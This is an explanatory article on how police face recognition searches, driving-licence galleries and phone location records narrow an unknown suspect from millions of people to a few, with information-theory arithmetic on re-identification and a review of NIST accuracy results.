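# How face recognition and mass surveillance data narrow an unknown person from millions to a few

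## The problem of finding one unknown person among millions

Facial identification means working out whose face a photograph shows. For most of the history of photography, police with a picture of a stranger had to find someone who knew the face. Now they can also use a computer program that compares the picture with stored photographs of named people and returns the most similar ones. In the United States, these stored photographs often come from driving-licence offices, which photograph most adults. Records of where phones have been can narrow the list of candidates further.

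Suppose a camera above a shop counter films a man emptying the till. The best frame shows his face from slightly above and a little blurred. Nobody in the shop knows him, and there is no bank card or number plate to trace. The police have the frame, the address and the time, but no suspect.

The candidate pool is everyone who could be that man, given what the police know so far. At the start, it includes every man of roughly the right age who could have reached the shop that afternoon. Because people travel, that may mean millions. Each further fact removes some of them. We measure the reduction in bits, where one bit is the amount of information that halves the pool.

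### Verification and identification

People use the phrase "face recognition" for two different jobs. Verification checks a claimed identity, as when a machine at a passport gate compares a traveller's live face with the picture in the passport. Identification starts without a name and looks for one. *The Perpetual Line-Up* (Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle, 2016), a Georgetown University investigation of American police practice, makes this distinction, and so does the EU's AI Act. In the Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, verification is a one-to-one comparison, while identification compares one person's data with the data of many people in a database.

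A phone that unlocks by face recognition checks only for its owner's face, so an impostor must resemble the owner to get in. In a database search, each additional person on file increases the chance that a stranger will resemble the person being sought. In Consumer Reports' *Federal Agencies Use DMV Photos for Facial Recognition*, Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, explains that unlocking a phone means comparing two face images, whereas a police search may run through millions of photographs, and that accuracy falls as the database grows.

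Database searches also differ in what the person in front of the camera implicitly claims. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), a report on commercial face-recognition programs by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts uses of the programs this way. A passenger boarding a cruise ship claims to be on the passenger list. An applicant for a driving licence claims not to hold one already under another name. The man in the shop makes no claim, and the police are simply trying to identify him.

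On the ship or at the licence office, the operator sets a high threshold, the similarity score below which the program returns nothing, and staff step in only when something looks wrong. For a crime-scene photograph, the threshold is effectively zero, so the program returns as many candidates as the investigator asked for, and a person always has to look through them.

### What goes into a face search and what comes out

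In the shop case, the camera frame is the probe, and the gallery is the database of photographs of named people. If the gallery contains a photograph of the man from the shop, that photograph is the probe's mate. The program finds the face in the probe, adjusts it to a standard size and angle, reduces it to a set of numbers, and scores gallery photographs by their similarity to the probe. The highest-scoring photographs form the candidate list.

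The ISO/IEC biometrics vocabulary (2017) defines a candidate as a database entry that a system has determined to be similar to the probe, which falls well short of making someone a suspect. The ranking reflects only similarity. Garvie and colleagues describe the process as probabilistic, yielding more likely and less likely matches rather than a yes or no. Most police systems show either the few most similar photographs or all those above some score, so the same ranking can produce a short list or a long one, depending on the cutoff.

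### What investigators could do before mass databases

Forensic scientists still use "face recognition" to mean the mental process by which an observer identifies a person as someone they have seen before, as well as the automated search. NIST's *Face Recognition*, an entry in a lexicon of forensic terms, covers both senses. Until computers could compare faces, investigators had only the mental process.

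The police could show the picture to the shop's regular customers, the neighbours and officers who knew the district. If that failed, they could publish it in newspapers, on posters or, in later years, on television. Publication reaches far more people, but it works only when somebody who knows the man sees the picture, recognises him and decides to call. If nobody calls, the police can rule out hardly anyone, because the man may be a visitor from another town, his friends may be protecting him, or the picture may be too poor for even his sister to recognise him.

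The other resource was a collection of photographs of people the police had already arrested. Police began photographing criminals in the 1840s, a few years after the invention of photography. By the mid-1850s the San Francisco detective Isaiah Lees had started a collection. Later in the century, Thomas Byrnes of the New York police popularised the name "rogues' gallery" with his own collection, which witnesses searched for a face they remembered. In 1888 the French police officer Alphonse Bertillon standardised how police took these photographs, which made them easier to compare.

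A rogues' gallery, like a modern face recognition database, was a collection of pictures with names attached, but it had two limits. A witness can look at only so many faces before they blur together, and the collection included only people who had been arrested, so a man who robbed a shop with no earlier record was not in it. Automated comparison removed the first limit but not the second, which other police databases shared for a long time. Garvie and colleagues note that the FBI's fingerprint and DNA files had historically come mainly or entirely from arrests and criminal investigations.

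### Starting from nearly everyone

Driving-licence registries widened the gallery to include people who had never been accused of a crime. People enter a registry because they want to drive or need an identity card. Their photographs are fairly good, because a clerk takes them specifically to show the face, and many states' renewal rules keep them reasonably recent. When police can search such a registry, they may find the robber's name through his licence photograph even if he has never been arrested.

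Garvie and colleagues draw two distinctions that are easy to confuse. A *search* can be targeted, when police look for one person they suspect of a crime, or a dragnet, when a system scans everybody who walks past a camera. A *database* can also be targeted, like a small watchlist, or a dragnet, like a file of licence holders. Searching the shop frame against licence photographs combines a targeted search with a dragnet database, because police have one picture from the past and a very large number of people to compare it with. Live scanning of a street for a handful of wanted people combines a dragnet search with a targeted database, because the system checks every passer-by against a short list.

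Phones add another kind of record, because carriers and app companies log where devices are. Investigators can ask for the devices that were near a place at a given time. This is usually called a geofence search, after the virtual boundary that police draw on a map. In the majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan explained that investigators use these searches when they know a crime happened at a certain place and time but have no suspect, and want to learn "who was there and so who might have done it". When they already have a suspect, she added, there are usually better methods, such as asking only for that person's location data. Macdonald (2026), in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*, describes geofence warrants as reversing the logic of most investigations.

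Time is as much of a problem as numbers. To learn where somebody was last month by following them, an officer would have needed a reason to start following them last month. Location records already exist when a crime comes to light. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in an earlier case that phone-company records cover everyone, including people who were not under suspicion when their phones created the records, and that police can use them to look back in time. Licence photographs also already exist, taken for reasons unrelated to the shop robbery.

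When police start from a suspect, something has already pointed to that person, perhaps a tip, a quarrel or a fingerprint on the till, and they look for evidence for or against him. Comparing his face with the frame from the shop can provide either. When police start from the population, they have no theory to test at first. They take nearly everybody and remove those who do not fit by appearance, whereabouts or whatever else is on record, and whoever remains becomes the suspect because they were not ruled out.

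This changes how strong a resemblance is as evidence. If a tip led the police to a man and his face then matches the frame, they have two separate reasons to suspect him. If the face search produced his name, the resemblance is already the reason they suspect him, so citing it again adds no evidence.

Rules for witness identification assume that police already have reason to suspect someone. In a photo line-up, a witness looks at a picture of the suspect among "fillers", pictures of people known to be innocent. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) cites American Psychological Association guidelines that police should have evidence-based grounds to suspect a person before putting that person in a line-up. Face recognition raises the question of whether a high place on a candidate list amounts to such grounds.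 This question rarely arose when suspects came from tips and quarrels.

The case for searching a whole population is that it can find someone whom no witness knows and no police file mentions, which older methods did badly. Garvie and colleagues, who want much tighter rules, accept that face recognition has caught violent criminals and fugitives. Kagan's opinion allows that geofence warrants can help solve hard cases, while noting some uncertainty about how often they work. One objection is to the principle of searching a great many people who have done nothing wrong. Another is that examining millions of people creates millions of chances to pick the wrong person.

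### Three questions about a shrinking pool

Suppose the police search the shop frame against seven million licence photographs, ask for twenty candidates, compare those twenty with phone records and end up with one name. It is better to judge this search on three separate questions than as a single success or failure: how far the pool shrank, whether the right man was still in it, and whether the remaining name proves anything.

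The search goes from seven million people to twenty because the investigator asked for twenty candidates, so the length of the list does not show how much the search has narrowed the pool. NIST points out that a program set to return a fixed number of candidates will do so for a photograph of anyone, including someone with no picture in the gallery. A blurred frame and a sharp portrait can both produce lists of twenty. How much the search has really narrowed the pool depends on how well the details in the frame distinguish this man from other people.

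It is harder to check whether the right man is still on the list, because the list looks much the same without him. He may be missing because he holds a licence from another state, or has none. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, call a probe "mate-present" or "mate-absent" according to whether the gallery contains the person, and they stress that an investigator with surveillance footage cannot know in advance which kind it is. If the mate is absent, every candidate is wrong, however good the program. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) treats this as a central difficulty of searching one face against many. Cases where the person is known in advance to be in the gallery are rare. NIST gives the example of identifying air crash victims from dental records, where a list of the people aboard limits who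 the dead can be.

A face search can also miss the man when his photograph is in the gallery. A poor frame or an old licence photograph may rank him too low to appear on the list. A low similarity score therefore does not rule a person out as an alibi does, because it may mean either that two photographs show different people or that they show the same person badly. NIST says that developers do not build these programs to exclude anyone. Phone records have a comparable weakness, since a robber who leaves his phone at home will not appear among the devices near the shop.

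A face recognition search picks out the people who look most like the man in the frame, so the innocent people on its list are there because they resemble him. The larger the gallery, the closer the best of these lookalikes tends to be. Argueta and colleagues searched galleries of different sizes that excluded the right person, put the closest lookalike from each into photo line-ups, and asked participants to pick out a face they had seen earlier. With larger galleries, participants were more likely to choose wrongly and more confident when they did. An officer or a shop assistant who agrees that the candidate looks like the robber is partly repeating the comparison that put him on the list. Making the case against him much stronger requires evidence that doesn't depend on his face and that would probably have turned out differently if he were the wrong man.

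## How many bits of information single out one person

Suppose the man in the shop opened the till with his left hand, and that one man in ten is left-handed. This detail cuts the candidate pool to a tenth of its size. Each bit of information halves the pool, so three bits would cut it to an eighth and four to a sixteenth. The detail is therefore worth between three and four bits. In general, a fact that fits a share p of the pool carries −log₂ p bits, which here is about 3.3. The base-2 logarithm counts halvings, including fractions of one.

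Information theorists call this quantity the fact's self-information, or surprisal, because rarer facts are more surprising. A primer by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, gives several examples. A star sign fits about one person in twelve and carries 3.58 bits. A birthday without the year carries 8.51 bits. A ZIP code, the American postcode, carries more bits when fewer people live there. In 2007, ZIP code 90210 in Beverly Hills had 21,733 residents, so living there carried 18.2 bits relative to the world's population. ZIP code 40203 in Louisville, Kentucky, had 452 residents, so living there carried 23.8 bits.

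Two answers to the same question can also give different amounts of information. In *Quantifying the information content of personal data*, the mathematician John Cook gives the example of tongue rolling, which perhaps 75% of people can do. Learning that somebody can do it gives 0.4 bits, and learning that they cannot gives 2. The average over the whole population, 0.81 bits, is the entropy of the question. Entropy is useful for comparing questions, but an investigator who has one answer about one man needs the self-information of that answer.

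### How many bits a pool requires

Singling out one person from a pool of N people takes log₂ N bits of information, because each bit halves the pool. That is about 33 bits for the world's 8.3 billion people, about 28.4 for the roughly 345 million people of the United States, about 23.3 for a driving-licence registry of 10 million, and about 20 for a city of one million. The world has 8,300 times as many people as the city but needs only 13 more bits.

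In practice, log₂ N bits are not quite enough to single out one person among N. The person sought is certain to fit the description, but strangers can also fit it by coincidence. If the description carries b bits, each stranger has a 2^−b chance of fitting it, so about N × 2^−b strangers will fit. When b equals log₂ N, that is about one stranger, so the investigator should expect two names, including the right one.

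The chance that no stranger fits is (1 − 2^−b)^(N−1), which in a large pool is almost exactly exp(−N × 2^−b). With log₂ N bits it is exp(−1), or 37%. There is another 37% chance that exactly one stranger fits, and a 26% chance that two or more do. An investigator who picked at random from everyone who fitted would name the right man 63% of the time. A few more bits improve matters quickly:

| Bits beyond log₂ N | Strangers expected to fit | Chance that nobody else fits |
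|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 88% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

For a registry of 10 million, then, a sensible target is about 33 bits rather than 23.

EFF adds the information from a birthday, residence in ZIP code 40203 and a person's sex to get 33.3 bits, slightly more than the 32.6 bits needed to single out one person from the world's population in 2007. It concludes that "we can probably say exactly who the person is". "Probably" is only just correct, since the chance that no other resident matches is 54%. With 452 residents and 730 possible combinations of birthday and sex, an average of about 0.6 other residents would match. EFF says in a footnote that a proper answer would use the real distribution of birthdays in the area.

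### Sex, birth date and postcode

Sex, full date of birth and postcode are the standard test of how little information it takes to single somebody out, because many organisations collect all three and none seems very revealing. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* gives average values for the United States: 13.8 bits for the ZIP code, 6.4 for age in years, 8.5 for the birthday and 1 for sex. The total is 29.7 bits, which is 1.3 more than it takes to single out one person in the country today. By the formula above, an average of about 0.4 other people should share a given person's details, and about two people in three should have a unique combination.

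The best-known estimate is higher. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated that ZIP code, sex and birth date probably singled out 87% of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University, compared the 1990 census count for each age band in each ZIP code with the number of possible combinations of sex and birth date. For example, the band from 19 to 24 spans six years, which gives 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. She counted everyone of that age in a ZIP code as likely to be unique if there were no more than 4,380 of them, and counted none of them if there were more.

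That rule overcounts unique people in groups just under the limit. If 4,000 people share 4,380 combinations, each has only about a 40% chance of having a combination nobody else has, so roughly 1,600 would be unique, but the rule counts all 4,000. In groups just above the limit, the rule counts nobody, although more than a third would be unique. Since 87% of the population fell in groups under the limit, the rule probably overcounts overall.

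Philippe Golle of the Palo Alto Research Center did not use the cut-off in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (2006). He used the 2000 census counts of males and females at each single year of age in 33,233 ZIP code areas, and assumed that births were spread evenly across the year. If n people share a sex, a year of birth and a ZIP code, the expected number who share their birthday with nobody else in the group is n × (364/365)^(n−1). In a group of 100, that is 76 people. Golle estimated that 63.3% of the whole country was unique in this way in 2000, and 61% in 1990, the year of Sweeney's data. He lacked the details of Sweeney's procedure and could not explain the gap between their results, but suspected that it was partly because the 1990 census files gave ages by ZIP code only in coarse bands. The cut-off seems at least as good an explanation.

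People in crowded ZIP codes are also harder to single out, because more of their neighbors share their sex and birth date. In *American Scientist*, Hayes (2014) imagined 300 million Americans spread evenly over 30,000 ZIP codes and 36,500 birth dates. Each ZIP code then has 5,000 men, of whom 4,360, again 87%, share a birth date with no other man there. A calculation on Cook's blog, with 25,000 people per ZIP code and 56,940 combinations of sex and birth date, gives about 64%.

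Near the threshold, a few bits make a large difference. When Golle replaced the full birth date with the month and year, which removes about five bits, the share of people who were unique fell from 63.3% to 4.2%. With the year alone, it was 0.2%. With the full date but the county in place of the ZIP code, it was 14.8%, and 43.6% of people were in a group of five or fewer. The second figure matters more to an investigator, because the police can check five people one by one.

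The share of people who are unique approaches 100% as more attributes are added. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, estimated that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. (The abstract gives the figure for "Americans", but the result in the body of the paper is for Massachusetts.) They could not count the people who share all 15 attributes directly, because there are too many possible combinations and published data usually cover only a sample of the population. Instead, they fitted a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that learns from a sample how common each answer is and how strongly each pair of attributes is associated. From this they estimated p, the share of the population with a given full combination, and then the chance (1 − p)^(n−1) that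 nobody else among n people has it.

They tested the model on 210 populations taken from census and survey files, where they could check its estimates against the true figures. When trained on a 1% sample, its estimate of the share of unique people was off by about four percentage points on average. About one in fifteen of the people it rated more than 95% likely to be unique were not. Jiang, Mosquera and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing*, later averaged two copula estimates and found a median error below 0.05, so the general approach seems sound.

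In 1997, Sweeney identified the hospital records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, from his sex, birth date and ZIP code. Rocher and colleagues later estimated a 58% chance that Weld was unique on those three details and a 77% chance that Sweeney had the right record. The second figure is higher because someone guessing between two matching people will still be right half the time. It would have been 99.8% if the records had also shown that Weld had five children.

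The statistician Stephen Evans objected, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at data anonymisation and privacy* (2019), that almost all of the paper's examples include an exact birth date and postcode, which British medical research databases withhold from researchers. His objection is fair for medical data and applies even more strongly to the shop robbery, because all of these estimates assume exact, correct facts. A witness who says the robber was about forty, give or take five years, supplies roughly three bits, compared with 14.9 for a birth date. If the robber is really fifty, the witness's estimate wrongly excludes him from the pool.

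### When bits add up and when they do not

Adding bits is the same as multiplying shares, and it works only when the facts are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help you guess the other. Birthday and sex are very nearly independent, so together they carry 8.5 + 1 = 9.5 bits. A star sign adds nothing once the birthday is known, and it adds less than usual if only the birth month is known. In EFF's example, 10 of the 31 days in December fall under Capricorn, so learning that someone born in December is a Capricorn adds 1.63 bits instead of the usual 3.58. In general, an investigator should measure each new fact against the people who still fit everything known so far, not against the whole population.

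Traits used to describe people often overlap. Suppose that among a million men, 15% are over sixty and 12% have grey hair. Multiplying the two shares gives 18,000 grey-haired men over sixty. But if two-thirds of the men over sixty have grey hair, the actual number is 100,000. An investigator who added the bits for age and hair colour would estimate the pool at less than a fifth of its true size.

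Dependence between facts can also make one of them more informative than usual. About seven in eight people in the United States were under 65 in 1990, so knowing that someone was under 65 ruled out few people nationally. But Sweeney found that ZIP code 60602 in Chicago consisted mainly of a retirement community, with fewer than twelve residents under 65, so the same fact ruled out nearly everyone there.

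*Privacy-Friendly Cohort Determination* (2026) describes an online advertising scheme that gives each web user one of 4,000 possible labels, which nominally carries up to 12 bits of information. If the user's internet address already reveals their employer, some of the label's information is not new. But fewer bits are then needed to single out the user, who only has to be told apart from colleagues behind the same corporate address.

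A subtler error comes from averaging over groups of unequal size. Suppose 500,000 out of a million people give the same answer to a question, and each of the others gives a unique answer. The question singles out half of the people and leaves the other half in a group of 500,000. Yet the average information is about 10.5 bits, the same as if the question had divided everyone into equal groups of about 700.

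In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) modelled facts worth 40 bits on average, seven more than are needed to single out one person in the world's population. In their model, an investigator would correctly match 99% of people when very small groups were scarce, but 45% when the distribution had a heavy tail, meaning that much of the average came from rare answers. Across 400 datasets, a forecast based on entropy alone had nearly eleven times the error of a model that added one number for the shape of the tail. Knowing that a kind of data contains 33 bits is therefore of little help in judging whether it would identify a particular person.

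### When a new fact increases uncertainty

Each fact so far has either fitted a candidate or ruled them out, but investigators more often have leads that make some candidates more likely than others. The remaining uncertainty can be measured by entropy, which is the negative sum of each candidate's probability times its base-2 logarithm. Two equally likely suspects leave 1 bit of uncertainty. If one of the two is 90% likely, the uncertainty is 0.47 bits.

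With leads of this kind, a true and relevant observation can leave an investigator less certain than before. *Does Additional Information Always Reduce Anonymity?* (Diaz, Troncoso and Danezis, 2007) describes an eavesdropper who wants to know which of five people received Alice's message. Based on Alice's habits, the eavesdropper gives the five people probabilities of 4%, 6%, 10%, 30% and 50%, which amounts to 1.78 bits of uncertainty. The message passes through a relay that delays and reorders traffic. Based on timing alone, the first person to receive something afterwards has a 50% chance of being the recipient, the next has 25%, and so on, which amounts to 2 bits of uncertainty. In this example, the five people receive messages in order from the least likely to the most likely according to Alice's habits. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one gives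 a nearly flat result of 25%, 18%, 15%, 23% and 19%. The uncertainty is now 2.3 bits, more than with either source alone.

A single observation can increase uncertainty, even though Claude Shannon proved that information never does so on average. His average covers everything the eavesdropper might have observed, and most of those observations would have helped. In the shop case, a face search might point strongly to one man and a phone record to another. With both results, the police would rightly be less sure than they were with only one.

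### From a unique description to a name

Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Those Prying Eyes* explains that 33 independent bits of information are enough to pick one person out of more than seven billion. The figure became a slogan in arguments about privacy. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, named his blog "33 Bits of Entropy" after it, and in 2011 the congresswoman Jackie Speier cited it in support of a bill against online tracking.

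*33 Bits of Nonsense*, a reply by Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, accepts the arithmetic but disputes what people infer from it. Facts can show that two records belong to the same person without showing who that person is, which Castro describes as the difference between "Hey, I've seen you before!" and "Hey, that's Bob!" Somebody's favourite colour identifies them only if a database links colours to names and nobody else in it has the same favourite. Castro adds that outliers in a dataset may be easy to identify while most people in it are not.

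A record can be unique and still not reveal a name if there is nothing to compare it with. For brain scans, *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (2026) rates separately how far data single a person out and how far they allow re-identification, which depends largely on links to public records. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026), which covers attempts to identify people from search queries, notes that people with detailed biographies online, such as lawyers, are easier to match.

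But lists with names on them exist and are often cheap. Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 people. *Re-identification risk for common privacy preserving patient matching strategies* used the voter lists of three whole states, Florida, North Carolina and Ohio. In *No silver bullet*, a response to a later paper by Castro and Ann Cavoukian, Narayanan and Felten (2014) point out that data brokers sell such information and that neighbours and relatives already know it. They argue that the share of people who can be identified in a dataset depends on what other data whoever is trying to identify them has at the time, so it is not a fixed property of the dataset. *Singling out people without knowing their names* (2025) explains that, under European data protection law, whether a person is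 identifiable similarly depends on the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

A person with a unique combination of details can still be hard to name, as a 2013 experiment shows. Sweeney's team studied volunteers who had posted their genetic data online without names, 579 of whom had given their sex, birth date and ZIP code. If Golle's 63% held for them, about 365 had a unique combination. Hayes reports that the team matched 130 of the 579 to unique entries in voter lists, and that the project's administrators confirmed at least 121 of those names. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) puts the total at 241, or 42%, with other public records included. Castro could cite the majority who stayed anonymous, and Narayanan and Felten could cite the 241 who did not, but the result depended on which lists the team could get.

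American police have better lists than Sweeney had, in the form of driving-licence registries, but these are still incomplete. Hayes cites a warning by Daniel Barth-Jones of Columbia University that nobody can prove a combination of attributes is unique without a perfect register of the population. If the robber has no licence and the police search a registry of 10 million people using a description containing 23.3 bits of information, there is still a 63% chance that it fits at least one person in the registry, and anyone it fits is innocent. With ten more bits, the chance of a false match falls to about one in a thousand.

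## How a face search turns one photograph into a short list

In the shop case, the police's best description of the robber is his face. A face recognition program scores how closely other faces resemble it. Police need this score because nobody can count how many people share a face, as they can count people who are left-handed or have a certain birth date.

### From a face to a template

The program first has to find the face. In the frame from the shop camera, it separates the robber's head from the shelves and posters behind him and locates his eyes, nose and mouth. It then rotates and scales the picture until these features are in standard positions, and crops out the rest. Mistakes at this stage undermine every later step. NIST examined the searches that the best programs failed in 2018 and found that some of the pictures contained a second face, such as one printed on a T-shirt.

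Next, the program computes a template, the list of numbers that stands for the face in later comparisons. It uses a deep convolutional neural network, which passes the image through many layers of adjustable filters. Developers train the network on photographs labeled by identity, repeatedly adjusting the filters so that photographs of the same person produce similar templates and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. Lighting, expression and haircut vary between photographs of one person, so the network learns to depend less on them and more on whatever stays the same.

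A network trained in this way also works on people who were not in the training photographs, which is why police can use it on a licence registry. According to NIST, early researchers trained their networks on photographs of around 10,000 people, and later ones used around ten million. Police forces rarely train networks themselves, and the program they install stays the same until they upgrade it.

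The numbers in a template do not usually correspond to features a person could name, such as the width of the nose. Their format is a trade secret. In 2018, template sizes ranged from under 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes, and one company's program could not use another's templates. A registry that changes supplier therefore has to compute new templates from its original photographs. The most accurate program that year used about 1,600 bytes per template. At that size, templates for 12 million people take about 19 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single server.

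The program computes the gallery's templates in advance. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines a gallery as a collection of templates with attached information, which may include names. When the police submit the shop frame, the program only has to compute one new template and compare it with those on file.

### Scores, ranks and thresholds

One common way to compare two templates is to scale them to the same length, multiply them number by number and add up the results. The total, called the cosine similarity, is 1 for identical templates and lower for less similar ones. Real templates contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the probe's template is (0.6, 0.8) and the gallery holds five people:

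| Rank | Gallery entry | Template | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adams | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.48 + 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 2 | Brown | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.17 + 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 3 | Clark | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.60 + 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 4 | Davis | (−0.60, 0.80) | −0.36 + 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 5 | Evans | (0.60, −0.80) | 0.36 − 0.64 | −0.28 |

An investigator can shorten this ranked list by keeping a set number of top matches or by setting a minimum score. A request for the top two returns Adams and Brown, whatever their scores. A score threshold of 0.90 also returns Adams and Brown, 0.95 returns only Adams, and 0.97 returns nobody.

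If the robber is Brown, the top-two list includes him in second place, but a search with a threshold of 0.95 returns only Adams, who is innocent. If the robber is not in the gallery, the top-two list still contains Adams and Brown. The correct result is then an empty list, which requires a threshold above 0.96.

A score means little unless you know how often photographs of two different people score as high. In a June 2026 talk, Patrick Grother of NIST showed two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2014 program from the Japanese company NEC scored the pair 0.562, and a 2025 program from the American company Paravision scored it 0.4118. On NEC's program, about one in 500 pairs of different people would score at least as high as the Lennon pair, so it failed to match him to himself. On Paravision's, fewer than one in two million would, so it matched him easily despite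 the lower score.

Investigators can also change a threshold during a search. Grother gave an example based on Clearview AI, a company that searches photographs collected from the web. If a search at a threshold of 45 returns nothing, the investigator may lower the threshold to 42 and get two leads, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8. Repeatedly lowering the threshold until somebody appears is in effect asking for a list of fixed length.

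### Two kinds of error

A search can miss the right person or return a wrong one, and testers measure these errors separately. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them. It depends on the size of the gallery, the number of candidates the investigator examines and the threshold. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that return somebody.

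When a search has no threshold, as in a crime-scene search, the program always returns a full list, so FPIR is 100%. A better program cannot lower that rate, so we can only measure how often the right person is missing from the list.

With a high threshold, most searches for people who are not in the gallery return nothing. A high threshold also causes more misses, because some people who are in the gallery score below it. NIST tests both settings, and their error rates are easy to confuse. A claim that a program is "99.9% accurate" usually means that its miss rate is 0.1%, which doesn't measure how it performs when the person is not in the gallery.

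### What NIST found in 2018

In 2018 NIST tested 203 programs from 51 companies and one university. The developers submitted compiled software, and NIST ran it on its own computers with police photographs that the developers had never seen. In the largest test, the gallery contained one recent mugshot of each of 12 million people. NIST searched it with 154,549 newer photographs of people who were in it, and with photographs of 331,254 people who were not.

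With no threshold, a program from NEC failed to put the right person first in about 480 of 154,549 searches (0.31%). More than half of these failures came from side views, pictures without a face and records filed under the wrong name. When NIST removed those, the rate fell to 0.13%. Real databases contain such mistakes too, so NIST advises adding an allowance for them to any miss rate from its tests.

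When NIST counted a search as successful if the right person was anywhere in the top 50, the NEC program's miss rate fell from 0.31% to 0.25%, and a Microsoft program's fell from 0.52% to 0.21%. But a reviewer who examines all 50 candidates has to reject at least 49 wrong people in each search to find the right person in a few more searches.

The results were much worse with a strict threshold. When NIST allowed only one in 1,000 searches for people not in the gallery to return anyone, the best program, another version from NEC, missed the right person in 5.8% of searches for people who were in the gallery, or about 9,000 times. Programs from Yitu and Microsoft missed 11.1% and 15.6%.

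The gap between 0.31% and 5.8% is mostly searches where the right person came first, but with a score that a stranger could also have reached. NIST put the share of such photographs at 5% or more. In the shop case, the robber could be at the top of the list and the police would still have no good way to tell him from a lookalike by the program's score.

NIST called the improvement since 2010 a revolution, with error rates falling about a hundredfold as developers moved to neural networks. But programs still differed greatly, even between versions from the same company. Between June and October 2018, NEC cut the share of searches that failed to rank the right person first from 3.2% to 0.31%, so a police force that had bought the earlier version would have missed about ten times as many people.

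### Results since 2018

The strict threshold remained difficult for some years. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, reported results for searches of 12 million people, with the threshold set so that one search in 1,000 for an absent person could return someone. The two best programs missed between 3% and 5% of people, and the other leading programs all missed more than 8%. One of the two best was the NEC program that had missed 5.8% in the earlier report. Its software had not changed, but NIST had since removed some unsuitable pictures from the test, which probably explains the better result.

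*FRVT 1:N Identification*, a page by Neurotechnology, one of the competing developers, gives miss rates for all eight tests in NIST's March 2023 round. The table shows the lowest miss rate that any program achieved in each test, so the figures may come from different programs. The last column gives Neurotechnology's own results, which are useful for comparison because its program ranked in the top 4% of 341 submissions for matching mugshots.

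| Probe | Gallery | Best, right person not ranked first | Best, with FPIR of 0.3% | Neurotechnology, with FPIR of 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot | 12 million mugshots | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.65% |
| Mugshot | 1.6 million mugshots | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| Webcam photograph | 1.6 million mugshots | 0.54% | 0.65% | 1.82% |
| Side view | 1.6 million mugshots | 5.17% | 5.89% | 16.00% |
| Border-crossing photograph | 1.6 million visa portraits | 0.09% | 0.16% | 0.72% |
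| Kiosk photograph | 1.6 million visa portraits | 3.87% | 4.77% | 24.12% |
| Border photograph, 10 or more years apart | 1.6 million border photographs | 0.45% | 1.23% | 6.82% |
| Mugshot, 12 or more years apart | 3 million mugshots | 0.23% | 0.20% | 2.86% |

(In the last row, the miss rate is lower with the threshold than without it. This can happen because the threshold test counts anyone who scores high enough, even in second place.)

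Searches with a threshold have improved, but a good deal less than the headline figures suggest. The best miss rate at 12 million fell from 5.8% to 0.12% in under five years, but the two figures come from different thresholds. The 2018 threshold allowed one in 1,000 searches for people not in the database to return someone, and the 2023 threshold allowed three. This difference matters because in both 2018 and 2021, the miss rates of the best programs stayed fairly flat until the threshold allowed only about one false result in 400 searches, and then rose steeply. The 2023 threshold is slightly looser than that point. With a threshold that allowed one false result in 100 such searches, NEC's program already missed only 0.4% of mugshot searches in 2018.

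ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), a trade-press summary, gives miss rates of 0.10% to 0.15% for several companies at the stricter setting of one in 1,000, without gallery sizes. These rates would be a large advance if correct, but the article may have attached the wrong threshold to older results. Its 0.12% figure for the French company Idemia matches the one implied by Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*, which reported that Idemia had matched 99.88% of faces in the 12-million mugshot test of early 2023.

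Announcements about the 2025 and 2026 rounds mostly give rankings instead of error rates. Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reported that the developer QazSmartVision led five categories of the one-to-many test in July 2025. Paravision said its new program made 66.6% fewer errors than its previous one in matching side views to mugshots. NIST then suspended testing until September 2025 to update its computers and introduce new sets of photographs, so results before and after the break may not be directly comparable.

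In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in all the mugshot tests, including the one with 12 million people. It also said that its errors in matching border photographs to visa portraits had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The company did not give the error rates. The change probably matters little to a police force, because in 2023 the best programs were already missing only about one person in 1,000 on photographs of this quality.

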